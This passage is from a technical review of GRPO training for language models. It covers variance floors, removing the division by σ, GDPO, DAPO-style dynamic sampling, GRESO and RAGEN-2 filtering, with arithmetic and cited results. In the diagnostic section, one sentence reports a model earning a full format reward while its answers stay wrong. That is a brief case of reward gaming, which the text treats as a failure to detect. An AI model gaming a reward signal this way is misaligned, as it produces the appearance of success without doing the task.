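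The method needs no second model or new rollouts, but it does need extra computation. With eight prompts and 16 rollouts each, the trainer must score 896 mismatched pairs that GRPO does not use.

Across runs that varied the entropy bonus, the KL penalty and the filtering of low-variance prompts, the best mutual-information score had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success. Entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14. This supports mutual information as the better monitor, but its correlation is moderate and is the highest among several related scores. The entropy correlations are too close to zero to give much reason to treat high entropy as harmful.

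Individual comparisons in the paper also show that the score and success don't always move in the same direction. Selecting prompts by answer length raised retrieval accuracy from 0.54 to 0.91, but peak success was 16%, against 17% without selection. Keeping only the highest- and lowest-scoring rollouts for each prompt lowered the mutual-information score from 0.83 to 0.20, yet success rose from 12.9% to 16.8%. A fall in mutual information is therefore a reason to read some outputs, but it is not enough on its own to justify stopping a run.

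Some runs had near-perfect formatting but low mutual information, so checking the output format can't replace measuring mutual information. On a narrow task, sound reasoning may fit several similar prompts, so the score is best compared with its value at the start of the run.

### From symptom to cause

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Many all-wrong groups from the start, with varied wrong answers | Prompts too hard | Resample one prompt 64 times |
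| All-correct share rises along with average reward | Prompts mastered | Resample a few prompts and test on new ones of the same type |
| Entropy falls and rollouts become nearly identical | Policy too peaked | Count distinct answers per group, then resample at a higher temperature |
| Verifier reward stays near zero although answers look reasonable or the format reward is near 1 | Answer extractor broken | Give the verifier the known answer in the model's usual format |
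| Groups have equal verifier rewards but nonzero advantages | Secondary reward dominating | Recompute the advantages from the verifier's reward alone |

More than one cause can be present at once. For example, too much supervised training can make a model's output distribution too peaked before reinforcement learning begins, which makes prompts look harder than they are.

Reading one all-wrong group by hand is often the quickest way to narrow down the causes. In an example from He and colleagues, the model must add up all integers c up to 25 for which x² − 7x − c has two rational roots. The answers shown are −8, −6 and 26. The correct total is −2, so the verifier was right to reject them, and their variety suggests the policy wasn't stuck on one answer. The problem was hard for the model. If −2 had appeared in an unexpected format, the extractor would have been at fault.

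Truncated answers, whose share TRL logs as `completions/clipped_ratio`, suggest that the token limit is the cause. Raising the limit for a test run shows whether it matters. When Chakma and colleagues raised it from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens, truncated answers fell from 9.6% to 3.2%, but the set of hard prompts changed no more than it did when they repeated the evaluation. The limit probably mattered much more in the GSM8K runs described earlier.

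Resampling a prompt 64 times with the training settings helps distinguish a very low solve rate from bad luck. Chakma and colleagues found that of 218 prompts excluded because they had earned no reward in training, the model solved 116 at least once in 128 later attempts. If all 64 attempts fail, the solve rate could still be as high as about 4.6% (at 95% confidence), and at that rate 31% of groups of eight would contain a correct answer.

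If correct answers appear only when the temperature is raised, the policy is probably too peaked. If they appear at the training temperature but score zero, the verifier is at fault. Verma describes runs where the format reward reaches 1 while accuracy stays at 0, either because the model has learned the format without the content or because it writes LaTeX and the extractor expects plain text. You can tell which without more training by passing the known answer through the extractor in both notations.

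## Variance floors and other changes to the denominator

When many groups have a σ close to zero, changing GRPO's denominator can stop them from producing full-size updates. The change can be as small as setting a minimum σ or as large as removing the division. Since σ also affects how much weight each prompt gets, some of these changes also alter what the model learns from groups whose σ isn't close to zero.

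### Five alternatives to dividing by σ

In the table, d is a rollout's reward minus the group mean. Half the rollouts in each group have one reward and half have another, so standard GRPO gives every rollout an advantage of about ±1, whatever σ is. The constants are only examples.

| Method | Advantage | σ = 0.0001 | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | d / (σ + 0.000001) | ±0.99 | ±1.00 | ±1.00 |
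| Larger ε | d / (σ + 0.05) | ±0.002 | ±0.17 | ±0.91 |
| Variance floor | d / max(σ, 0.05) | ±0.002 | ±0.20 | ±1.00 |
| Threshold | 0 if σ < 0.05, otherwise d / σ | 0 | 0 | ±1.00 |
| No division | d | ±0.0001 | ±0.01 | ±0.50 |
| Batch-level σ of 0.4 | d / 0.4 | ±0.0003 | ±0.025 | ±1.25 |

All five alternatives shrink the update from the group with σ = 0.0001, like the one in the earlier length-penalty example, to almost nothing. A larger ε also shrinks updates from groups with an ordinary spread of rewards. With ε = 0.05, an evenly split group of right and wrong answers loses 9% of its update, and a group of eight with one correct answer loses 13%. A floor leaves both updates unchanged. A threshold does too, but a group just below it contributes nothing while a group just above it contributes a full-size update.

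With a floor, GRPO divides by σ_min whenever a group's σ falls below it, so the advantages in those groups stay proportional to the actual differences in reward. Other groups are treated as in ordinary GRPO. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, σ cannot exceed 0.5, so a floor of 0.5 or more has the same effect as skipping the division and multiplying every advantage by a constant.

The floor also limits how much a small change in one reward affects its advantage. In a group of eight whose standard deviation is below a floor of 0.05, the advantage changes by 17.5 times the change in reward, compared with 7,500 times in the length-penalty example. The noise bound in *RAGEN-2* improves in the same way, since σ_min² replaces the much smaller σ² in its denominator.

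A floor can also restore the effect of a small reward term's coefficient. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) shows that when every rollout fails and an extra reward supplies most of the remaining differences, lowering that reward's coefficient has no effect until the reward's spread approaches ε or the spread of the other reward terms. With a floor, the coefficient takes effect once the group's total spread falls below σ_min.

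### Setting a floor, and where it does nothing

A floor cannot revive a unanimous group, because d is zero for every rollout whatever the denominator.

With purely binary rewards, a low floor has no effect. The smallest σ in a mixed group is √(G − 1)/G, which is 0.433 for four rollouts, 0.331 for eight and 0.242 for 16. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation has a minimum of 0.354 for eight.) A floor above the minimum only shrinks the advantages of real successes and failures. At G = 8, a floor of 0.4 reduces the advantage of a lone correct answer from 2.65 to 2.19.

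A floor is easiest to apply when the reward is binary with small bonuses or penalties added. A floor of 0.3 barely changes the advantages in mixed groups of eight, but it reduces those in the length-penalty group from ±0.99 to ±0.0003.

For a graded reward, the floor should depend on the smallest reward difference that matters. If the reward is the fraction of ten unit tests passed, and one rollout out of eight passes one test more than the others, σ is 0.033. A floor of 0.03 preserves the full update for that group, while a floor of 0.1 reduces the better rollout's advantage from 2.65 to 0.875. The floor is in the same units as the reward, so a developer who multiplies all the rewards by ten must also multiply the floor by ten.

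These recommendations rest on arithmetic, because no published experiment appears to vary a floor while holding everything else fixed. In *NetRL*, Peng, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to make network decisions, such as choosing the quality of a video stream, and set all the advantages in a group to zero when σ was below 0.00001. Their full algorithm scored 0.89 on video quality, compared with 0.84 for ordinary GRPO, but it also searches several steps ahead to estimate the value of each action, so the comparison does not show whether the threshold helped. A threshold this low would also leave the length-penalty group's advantages at full size, because that group's σ is ten times the threshold.

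*Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* comes closer to testing a floor. Its method puts a lower bound on the scale that divides the rewards and varies the update size smoothly with the group's spread. The gradient norm spiked less often than with ordinary GRPO, and groups with very small σ dominated less. A floor should have these effects, but the experiment introduced both changes together.

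### Removing the division

Zichen Liu and colleagues introduced Dr. GRPO in 2025. According to Bay and Yearick, Liu's group removed the division by σ because it gives very easy and very hard prompts more weight than medium ones. Dr. GRPO also removes GRPO's division by response length, so comparing the two methods usually tests both changes at once.

Without the division by σ, the advantage is the reward minus the group mean. This is almost the same as an older method called leave-one-out, which compares each rollout with the average of the others. If bᵢ is the average reward of the other G − 1 rollouts, then

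rᵢ − mean = ((G − 1)/G)(rᵢ − bᵢ)

In a group of eight, the Dr. GRPO advantage is always 7/8 of the leave-one-out advantage, a difference that a slightly higher learning rate can offset. A lone correct answer, for example, gets 0.875 instead of 1. Since the leave-one-out baseline bᵢ does not depend on the rollout being scored, subtracting it leaves the expected gradient equal to the gradient of the average reward. Dr. GRPO's expected gradient therefore points in the same direction, for graded rewards as well as binary ones.

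Removing the division by the standard deviation also makes the reward gradient smaller. With binary rewards, an evenly split group's update shrinks by half, and at G = 8 the update from a lone success shrinks to a third. The KL penalty doesn't change, so the same β gives it two to three times as much weight relative to the reward. Adam can compensate when all gradients shrink together, but it can't restore the balance between the reward and the penalty. A fair comparison should therefore set β to zero or adjust it.

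### How division changes the objective

For binary rewards, the group-standard-deviation identity shows what each version of the algorithm optimizes. Yang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *GradAlign*, a paper on choosing training problems, show that a correct rollout's score vector averages ∇p/p and a wrong one's averages −∇p/(1 − p), where ∇p is the gradient of the solve rate. The average difference is therefore

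s₊ − s₋ = ∇p / (p(1 − p))

In a very large group, σ² is p(1 − p). Without division, the update is σ²(s₊ − s₋), which comes to ∇p, so training raises the solve rate itself. With division, the update is

σ(s₊ − s₋) = ∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇(2 arcsin √p)

With division by the group's standard deviation, GRPO maximizes 2 arcsin √p, where p is the success rate on a prompt. This function is steepest near p = 0 and p = 1, and statisticians have long used it to give estimated proportions a roughly constant variance. Raising the success rate on one prompt from 1% to 5% adds 0.25 to the objective, while raising it on another from 50% to 54% adds only 0.08. Without the division, both four-point improvements would count equally.

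In Bay and Yearick's model with one parameter per prompt, GRPO's updates are still larger for medium prompts than for extreme ones, although dividing by the standard deviation narrows the gap. The large-group update at p = 0.05 is 44% as large as at p = 0.5 with division, and 19% as large without it.

The effect is also much weaker in small groups, because extreme prompts often produce unanimous groups. The next table uses Bay and Yearick's exact formula for finite groups to show the weight GRPO gives a small improvement in p, relative to the same improvement at p = 0.5. Without division, every entry would be 1.

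| Solve rate p | G = 8 | Very large group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 or 0.75 | 1.09 | 1.15 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 1.25 | 1.67 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 1.33 | 2.29 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 1.41 | 5.03 |

At G = 8, this ratio cannot exceed 1.43, so the difficulty bias is modest at the usual group size. Bay and Yearick used the solve rates in Big-Math to calculate each prompt's share of the gradient. Prompts with p below 0.1 or above 0.9 would receive 13.9% of the gradient without division and 24.7% with division in very large groups. In their simulated training with groups of eight, the shares were 14.3% and 17.0%.

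Over the simulation's 150 steps, GRPO raised the average solve rate of the hardest quarter of prompts to 0.99, while Dr. GRPO reached 0.88. This supports the idea that dividing by σ helps with hard prompts, but the size of the gap is difficult to interpret because, at the same learning rate, the division makes every update at least twice as large. GRPO may have done better partly because it learned faster on all prompts. The simulation also doesn't model transfer from easy prompts to hard ones. Bay and Yearick leave open whether the extra weight on hard prompts improves generalization in a real model.

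The bias matters even less in a narrow dataset whose prompts have similar solve rates, because division scales all the updates by about the same factor. It becomes relevant if a few hard prompts remain after the model has learned the rest. It also gives more weight to prompts the model has nearly mastered, which may be worthwhile if the task requires 99% reliability instead of 95%.

### Graded rewards can change the direction

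For a single prompt with binary rewards, division changes the length of the expected update but not its direction. Yang, Du and colleagues prove this for any group of at least two rollouts and give a counterexample for graded rewards.

Suppose a model chooses among three answers with rewards of 0, 1 and 3, each with probability 1/3, and each group has two rollouts. The gradient of the average reward with respect to the model's raw scores for the three answers is (−4, −1, 5)/9. Following this gradient lowers the middle answer's score because its reward of 1 is below the average of 1.33. But with two rollouts, dividing by σ removes everything about the reward difference except its sign. The expected GRPO update becomes (−2, 0, 2)/9, which doesn't change the middle answer's score because that answer is equally likely to be the better or the worse of two different answers.

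The two directions are only about 11 degrees apart, but other rewards can make the update favour the wrong choice. In a coding task with three tests, for example, one approach might always pass a single test and earn 1/3, while another passes all three 40% of the time and none otherwise, for an average of 0.4. In groups of two, the first approach wins 60% of its comparisons with the second, so GRPO favours it even though its average reward is lower. Without division by σ, the second approach's full successes would count for more, and training would favour it. A very large group also avoids the problem, because σ is then nearly the same every time the prompt comes up.

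*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) found that dividing by σ measurably changed a trained model's mix of answers. It used a bonus for diverse answers, so each rollout's reward depended on the others in its group. The division changed the predicted mix at the end of training by up to 0.19, and a 9-billion-parameter model came within 0.01 of the predictions for groups of four and eight. The effect was usually smaller in the paper's other tests, and its main experiments leave out the division.

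### Conflicting results from removing the division

In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, training without division improved results on writing tasks and increased variety, especially when training also rewarded answers that differed in meaning. On a benchmark that counts distinct answers to the same prompt, removing the division raised the score from 3.35 to 5.49 with that added reward, and from 2.08 to 2.28 when training rewarded quality alone.

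On competition maths with binary rewards, the same change made almost no difference. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 10,000 problems and tested it on four benchmarks. Average accuracy was 23.40% with division and 23.50% without, and the chance of at least one correct answer in 128 attempts was 53.42% with division and 53.37% without. They attribute the similarity to the lack of noise in the rewards. The narrow range of σ in mixed groups of eight is enough to explain it.

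*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports a similar result for a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. After 80 steps, two Dr. GRPO runs scored 52.9% and 54.4%, while a standard GRPO run scored 52.6%. The difference is no larger than the variation between runs, and Dr. GRPO's change to length normalization could also have contributed to it.

Removing the division did serious harm in one tool-calling experiment. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools, using four rollouts per prompt. Each answer earned 0 or 1 for following the required format, plus a score from −3 to 3 for calling the right tool with the right inputs. The table gives averages over five runs and includes their own method, also called GDPO.

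| Training | Tool-calling accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without division | 29.26% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |

Liu, Dong and colleagues suggest that removing the division made training unstable. A more specific explanation is that the rewards have different ranges. If two rollouts follow the format and two don't, with equal tool scores, their advantages are ±1 with division and ±0.5 without it. If all four follow the format equally but two have a tool score of 3 and two have −3, the advantages are ±1 with division and ±3 without it. The two groups therefore have equal weight with division, but without it the first has one-sixth the weight of the second. This doesn't fully explain why format accuracy fell below its untrained level, but the updates may have favoured answers that earned a high tool score without the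 required format. Repeating the experiment with equal reward ranges would test this explanation.

This account also explains the conflicting results. Enlarging small reward gaps hurt the writing model, where those gaps could be noise, but it helped the tool-calling model learn a format whose reward had a much smaller range. With one binary reward, the gap is always 1, so there is little for division to equalize. A developer who removes the division from a run with several rewards should first check that each reward's range reflects its importance.

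### One σ for the whole batch

Batch-level scaling subtracts each group's own mean but divides every group by the same number:

A = (r − group mean) / σ_batch

Here σ_batch is the standard deviation of all the rewards in the batch. Within one training step, dividing by it gives groups the same relative weights as not dividing at all. But the overall scale adapts from step to step, so the developer doesn't have to adjust the learning rate to the size of the rewards. Jian Hu's REINFORCE++ (2025) also normalizes across the batch.

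Bian, Luo and colleagues (2026) used batch-level scaling in *TRiMS* to train models to reason more briefly. They cut answers off at 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, which made correct answers rare in many groups of 16. Scaling by group produced advantages as high as 3.75, the maximum for a lone success when scaling uses the sample standard deviation. Batch-level scaling halved this to 1.88, which implies that σ_batch was close to 0.5.

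In Bian and colleagues' comparison, reward dropped sharply near step 280 in the run with group scaling, and accuracy on AMC, a maths benchmark, fell below 5%. The run with batch scaling stayed above 10%. Bian and colleagues argue that large advantages moved token probabilities out of the clipping range too quickly during repeated updates on the same batch. That mechanism would not apply to a trainer that makes one update per batch. Both accuracies are very low compared with the 61.1% and 79.5% that the paper's two models scored on AMC23 before training. The comparison supports using batch scaling to keep this difficult setup from getting worse, but it is weak evidence that batch scaling improves ordinary training.

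Batch scaling can fail the same way group scaling does if rewards become nearly uniform across the whole batch. Suppose a model has mastered a narrow task and every answer in the batch is correct, so that rewards differ only by a small length penalty. σ_batch is then tiny, so the length differences again produce full-size updates. A single wrong answer among 64 would raise σ_batch to about 0.12 and nearly remove the effect. A batch-level σ therefore still needs a floor late in narrow training.

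### GDPO's separate scale for each reward

When a task has several rewards, GRPO adds them together before normalizing, which can hide differences between rollouts. Suppose a group has two rollouts and two binary rewards. If the first rollout earns neither reward, the advantages are −1 and +1 whether the second earns one reward or both.

GDPO normalizes each reward within the group first and adds the results afterwards:

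A = w₁(r₁ − mean₁)/σ₁ + w₂(r₂ − mean₂)/σ₂

The weights w set the importance of each reward. With both weights at 1, the rollout that earns both rewards now has an advantage of +2, compared with +1 for a rollout that earns only one. GDPO then subtracts the average of these sums over the batch and divides by their standard deviation, so that adding rewards does not make the updates larger. Liu, Dong and colleagues found that training sometimes failed without this last step.

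GDPO does not preserve every difference between rollouts. In the paper's example, the first two of three rollouts earn only one reward and the third earns only the other. All three totals are 1, so GRPO gives zero advantages. According to the paper, GDPO should give nonzero advantages, but with equal weights the two normalized rewards cancel exactly, so GDPO distinguishes these rollouts only if the weights differ.

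Because GDPO normalizes each reward separately, it divides a tiny length penalty by that penalty's own small σ. The penalty can then have a full-size effect even in groups with both right and wrong answers, where it would barely matter in GRPO. To reduce that effect, the developer must lower the weight w, not the penalty itself. This works as long as some groups in the batch contain both right and wrong answers. If none do, the final batch normalization enlarges the length term again.

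The experiments in *GDPO* partly avoid this problem by using a binary length reward, which gives 1 to answers of up to 4,000 tokens and 0 to longer ones. On AIME, a difficult maths competition, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B scored 29.4% after GDPO training and 23.1% after GRPO. After GDPO, 6.5% of answers exceeded the limit, compared with 10.8% after GRPO. The untrained model scored 29.8% but exceeded the limit 91.5% of the time, so GDPO mainly preserved accuracy while shortening the answers. The two methods' results were closer for larger models, and GRPO was slightly more accurate on some benchmarks.

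Changing the length reward helped more than changing its weight. Halving the weight barely affected how often DeepSeek-R1-7B exceeded the length limit. When Liu, Dong and colleagues gave the length reward only to correct answers, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, although the share of answers over the limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. This change removes one source of misleading updates before any division, because every rollout in an all-wrong group earns zero for length as well as correctness, so the model gets no reward for making its wrong answers shorter.

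## Dynamic sampling, which discards or replaces unanimous groups

Changing the denominator can't make a unanimous group useful, so dynamic sampling discards these groups and generates others until the batch contains only mixed ones. In many language-model recipes, the idea comes from *DAPO* (Qiying Yu, Zheng Zhang and colleagues, 2025), where it is one of several changes to GRPO. In *DemoStart* (2024), robotics researchers had already filtered out tasks without reward variance.

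### DAPO's procedure and results

For each batch, DAPO works as follows:

1. Draw prompts from the dataset and generate G rollouts for each with the current model.
2. Score the rollouts with the verifier.
3. Discard every group in which all the answers are correct or all are wrong, and add the others to a buffer.
4. If the buffer holds too few groups, return to step 1 without updating the model.
5. Once the buffer is full, compute advantages with GRPO's formula and update the weights.

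The filter counts correct answers instead of checking whether σ is zero. DAPO also penalizes overlong answers, so rewards can differ even within a group whose answers are all correct. Discarding such a group prevents an update based on length alone.

Qiying Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on about 17,000 maths problems, with 512 prompts per batch and 16 rollouts per prompt. They added their changes to GRPO one at a time and measured accuracy on AIME 2024.

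| Configuration | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + ignoring answers cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| + wider clipping range | 38 |
| + gradual penalty for overlong answers | 41 |
| + averaging the loss over tokens | 42 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50 |

Dynamic sampling brought the largest gain, but the table gives only one score per configuration, on a test of 30 problems. Dynamic sampling was also added last, so its effect on plain GRPO is unknown.

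Qiying Yu and colleagues report that the extra sampling did not significantly lengthen training. When training has to wait for the longest answers in a batch, the additional answers can be generated on hardware that would otherwise sit idle. The run also reached the same accuracy in fewer steps than without dynamic sampling.

### Dropping groups compared with replacing them

Dropping unanimous groups without replacing them doesn't change the direction of the reward gradient. Suppose m of the N groups in a batch are mixed. The others contribute zero, so the sum over groups is the same without them. If the trainer still divides by N, the reward gradient doesn't change, and if it divides by m, the gradient becomes N/m times as large.

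Dropping unanimous groups saves computation in the update. It can also remove the KL penalty and entropy bonus from these groups, which have no reward signal, though that may not be enough to stabilize a run. With a 7-billion-parameter model on hard problems, *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) found that filtering unanimous groups out of both terms reduced instability but did not prevent it. Training was most stable when neither term was used at all.

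Discarding unanimous groups can shrink the batch considerably. In *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026), GRPO generated 2,048 rollouts per step in groups of eight. Over the first 200 steps, an average of 692 rollouts per step belonged to mixed groups for Qwen3-0.6B and 902 for Qwen3-1.7B. Most of the rest belonged to all-wrong groups.

Replacing the discarded groups makes the update less noisy. The standard error of an average over m groups falls as 1/√m, so doubling the number of mixed groups reduces the error by 29%. But if half of the groups are unanimous, an ordinary GRPO batch with twice as many prompts has the same expected number of mixed groups, drawn from the same distribution. Without penalty terms, dynamic sampling is therefore close to ordinary GRPO with a batch that grows as unanimous groups become more common, so a fair test gives both methods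 the same number of rollouts.

Koyluoglu's experiments roughly make that comparison. Each run trained Qwen3-1.7B for 250 steps with groups of eight, with the learning rate tuned for each setting. With random prompts, accuracy was 40.2% at 64 rollouts per step and 41.4% at 128. With DAPO's sampling, which generated 137 rollouts per step to keep 64, it was 42.5%. Doubling the random-prompt batch therefore captured about half of DAPO's gain. The remaining 1.1 points could be due to chance, since the paper's standard errors for its average gains imply an uncertainty of about 0.8 points for a single comparison.

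*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* compares dropping and replacing directly, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B, groups of eight and three runs per method.

| Method | MATH accuracy | Rollouts used in updates | Rollouts generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 65.0 ± 1.4 | 100% | 1.0× |
| Drop unanimous groups | 67.1 ± 1.3 | 62.4% | 1.0× |
| Replace them, as in DAPO | 68.3 ± 1.6 | 54.4% | 1.8× |

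Replacing unanimous groups required 80% more rollouts than dropping them but scored only 1.2 points higher. The paper uses no KL penalty, so the gain from dropping probably reflects larger updates or chance. On GSM8K, in the same comparison, all three methods scored about 20 points below the untrained model, so those results are hard to interpret.

Replacement doesn't always help. In *Cost-Aware Learning* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 71.2% over four benchmarks with ordinary GRPO and 70.6% with dynamic sampling.

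### The cost of a full batch

Let u be the probability that a newly generated group is unanimous, and E the average number of groups needed to get a mixed one. The first group always costs one draw, and with probability u the search starts again. Therefore E = 1 + uE, which gives

E = 1 / (1 − u)

For a prompt with solve rate p, u is p^G + (1 − p)^G. The table shows the average number of groups sampled for each one kept, with the total number of rollouts in parentheses.

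| Solve rate p | G = 8 | G = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 (8) | 1.0 (16) |
| 0.25 or 0.75 | 1.1 (9) | 1.0 (16) |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 1.8 (14) | 1.2 (20) |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 3.0 (24) | 1.8 (29) |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 12.9 (104) | 6.7 (108) |

On very hard or very easy prompts, dynamic sampling needs only slightly more rollouts to produce a larger group that it keeps. At p = 0.05, producing a kept group of 16 takes on average about 20% more rollouts than producing a kept group of eight.

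DAPO draws new prompts instead of retrying the same ones, so u in the formula is the average unanimity rate over the dataset. The 44% rate that Bay and Yearick calculated for Big-Math implies 1.8 draws per kept group. In their simulation, dynamic sampling needed 3.5 times as many rollouts as ordinary GRPO. The simulation resampled unanimous groups, so the extra rollouts went mostly to very easy and very hard prompts. It also ran until the model had nearly mastered most prompts.

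The way a trainer refills the batch can further increase the number of rollouts. *MR-IQA-2* (2026) trained a model to rate image quality, a narrow task with graded scores. Only 15.75% of its GRPO groups had equal rewards, which implies 1.19 draws per kept group, but DAPO generated 1.87 times as many rollouts as GRPO. One possible reason is that the trainer generated a full new batch whenever a few groups were missing. Another is that it also replaced groups with low but nonzero variance. Training time per epoch rose by about 40%, while the average correlation with reference scores improved by less than 0.01, and the researchers went back to GRPO.

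### Skipping prompts that will probably be unanimous

DAPO identifies a unanimous group only after generating it. GRESO, which Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Act Only When It Pays*, introduced, uses each prompt's history to predict the result. In a GRPO run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, more than 90% of the prompts that gave a unanimous group in one epoch (a pass through the dataset) had also done so in an earlier one. About 20% of previously unanimous prompts later gave mixed groups, so GRESO skips prompts at random instead of removing them. The probability of skipping a prompt is

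1 − e^z

where z is the number of unanimous groups it has produced in a row and e is an exploration rate. With e = 0.5, GRESO skips a prompt half the time after one unanimous group and 88% of the time after three.

GRESO keeps separate exploration rates for all-correct and all-wrong prompts. After each step, it adjusts each rate by one percentage point, aiming for 8.3% all-correct groups and 16.7% all-wrong groups. It therefore retries all-wrong prompts more often than all-correct ones. GRESO also sizes each replacement batch to the number of missing groups instead of always generating a full batch. If 20 groups are missing and 60% of the groups generated so far were unanimous, it generates 1.25 × 20 / 0.4, or about 63 groups, where the factor of 1.25 is a safety margin.

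For three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, GRESO's average benchmark accuracy stayed within 0.6 points of dynamic sampling's. On one dataset, the 7-billion-parameter model needed 6.3 million rollouts to reach its best checkpoint with GRESO, compared with 13.1 million with dynamic sampling, and 1,000 training steps took 88 hours instead of 178. Generation took 156 of those 178 hours, so the extra rollouts added substantially to training time in this setup.

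A per-prompt history is useful only if prompts repeat. In Koyluoglu's runs, prompts came up at most 0.21 times on average. The Thompson-sampled curriculum used in that study instead groups prompts into nine bins by how many of eight initial attempts were correct. It estimates the current σ for each bin and draws mostly from the bins with the highest estimates, occasionally retrying the others. The next table compares this method with simpler ones.

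| Prompt selection | Accuracy | Unanimous groups in updates | Rollouts per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.2% | 46% | 64 |
| Remove prompts with 0 or 8 correct before training | 41.2% | 18% | 64 |
| Fixed weights favouring harder solvable prompts | 41.6% | 19% | 64 |
| Thompson-sampled curriculum | 42.3% | 11% | 64 |
| DAPO | 42.5% | 0% | 137 |

The curriculum matched DAPO with fewer than half the rollouts per step, but the table excludes the initial eight attempts at each of 37,970 prompts. Those attempts total about 304,000 rollouts, 19 times the 16,000 in one of these training runs. This extra sampling makes sense if many runs share the measurements or if the dataset is small. A narrow dataset of 500 prompts would need only 4,000 initial rollouts.

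Other methods also estimate difficulty in advance. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) keeps prompts with intermediate predicted solve rates, using an estimator that learns during training. *ThinkPrior* (2026) uses difficulty estimates to choose candidates for DAPO's refill loop, which it limits to four rounds.

### Giving some prompts more rollouts

Instead of replacing a hard prompt, a trainer can keep sampling it. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) does this until a prompt has enough correct and incorrect answers or reaches a limit. If one of each is enough, the expected number of rollouts is

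1 + p/(1 − p) + (1 − p)/p

Suppose rollouts are sampled one at a time until the group has both a correct and a wrong one. The first is correct with probability p, and a wrong one then takes 1/(1 − p) more attempts on average. If the first is wrong, a correct one takes 1/p more on average. The expected total is 3 rollouts at p = 0.5, 20 at p = 0.05 and 100 at p = 0.01. For hard prompts, this is close to the number needed when repeatedly drawing groups of eight for the same prompt, so stopping early saves few rollouts, and the main benefit is that these prompts stay in the batch.

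Adaptive allocation can also direct rollouts away from prompts the model never solves. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) predicts each prompt's solve rate and divides a fixed budget to minimize the total variance of the gradient. With a leave-one-out baseline, a prompt with n rollouts contributes a/(n − 1) to this variance, where a depends on the prompt. The best allocation makes n − 1 proportional to √a, within set limits. If the model never solves a prompt, every gradient estimate for it is zero, so the variance is also zero. With a perfect predictor, the method would therefore give that prompt the minimum number of rollouts, even though it may be where the model has most to learn.

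Two later methods allocate rollouts differently. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) keeps GRPO's total budget but divides it to maximize expected usefulness, as measured by, for example, reward variance. *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives fewer rollouts to prompts that repeatedly produce no useful advantages, and more to prompts that matter most for its estimate of which data suits the target task.

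### RAGEN-2's filter by reward variance

*RAGEN-2* ranks the prompts in a batch by reward variance and keeps just enough of the highest-ranked ones to account for a set share of the total variance, such as 90%. It drops the rest without replacing them.

This filter can remove mixed groups as well as unanimous ones. Suppose a batch has four evenly split groups of eight, one group of eight with a single correct answer, and three unanimous groups. With binary rewards, the variance is 0.25 for each evenly split group and 0.109 for the group with one correct answer, for a total of 1.109. The evenly split groups account for just over 90% of that total, so the filter discards the group with one correct answer.

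The next table shows peak success rates in percent for Qwen2.5-3B, first without the filter and then with it. In FrozenLake the model navigates slippery ice, in MetaMathQA it answers maths questions, and in Countdown it writes an arithmetic expression that equals a target number.

| Algorithm | Sokoban | FrozenLake | MetaMathQA | Countdown | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.9 → 28.9 | 67.0 → 77.9 | 92.6 → 93.2 | 97.9 → 97.9 | +6.9 |
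| DAPO | 16.2 → 21.3 | 66.8 → 68.9 | 90.8 → 93.6 | 95.7 → 97.3 | +2.9 |
| GRPO | 12.1 → 21.1 | 70.9 → 67.9 | 91.2 → 92.4 | 95.7 → 97.9 | +2.4 |
| Dr. GRPO | 12.1 → 11.7 | 23.2 → 23.8 | 91.2 → 92.6 | 96.5 → 97.9 | +0.8 |

The paper gives GRPO's average change as +3.7, but its four results average +2.4. Most of that comes from Sokoban.

Spreading the same rollout budget over more prompts can work as well as filtering. On Sokoban, filtering raised success from 15.6% to 23.6% with eight prompts and 16 rollouts each. Without filtering, 128 prompts with one rollout each also reached 23.6%. GRPO can't use groups of one, but the result suggests that the original runs had too few prompts per step. Filtering did reduce the time per step by 26% to 41%, because fewer rollouts entered the update.

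On FrozenLake, the filter lowered GRPO's success by 3.0 points in the main comparison and by 5.0 in another with different batch settings. In the second comparison, all the prompts had substantial reward variance, so the filter discarded useful data. The researchers suggest checking the ratio of the standard deviation of the prompts' reward variances to their mean. It was 0.33 on FrozenLake and at least 1.16 in two Sokoban settings where filtering helped. Three settings are too few to establish a threshold, but the check needs only one batch.

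Randomness in the environment also weakens the filter. On FrozenLake, filtering had a clear advantage at randomness settings from 0% to 50%, but the advantage disappeared at 80% to 100%. When luck determines the outcome, reward variance no longer identifies prompts where better actions would help. *DemoStart* describes the same problem in a task where a robot hand dropped a cube from a height. The result was almost random, so the task kept passing the filter late into training.

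### Use in large training runs

Several published recipes use a form of this filter. *Olmo 3* (2025) removes groups with identical rewards and uses a more efficient version of dynamic sampling to keep the batch size constant. It also omits the division by σ. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) reports steady improvement on AIME 2024 after filtering out groups with zero advantages.

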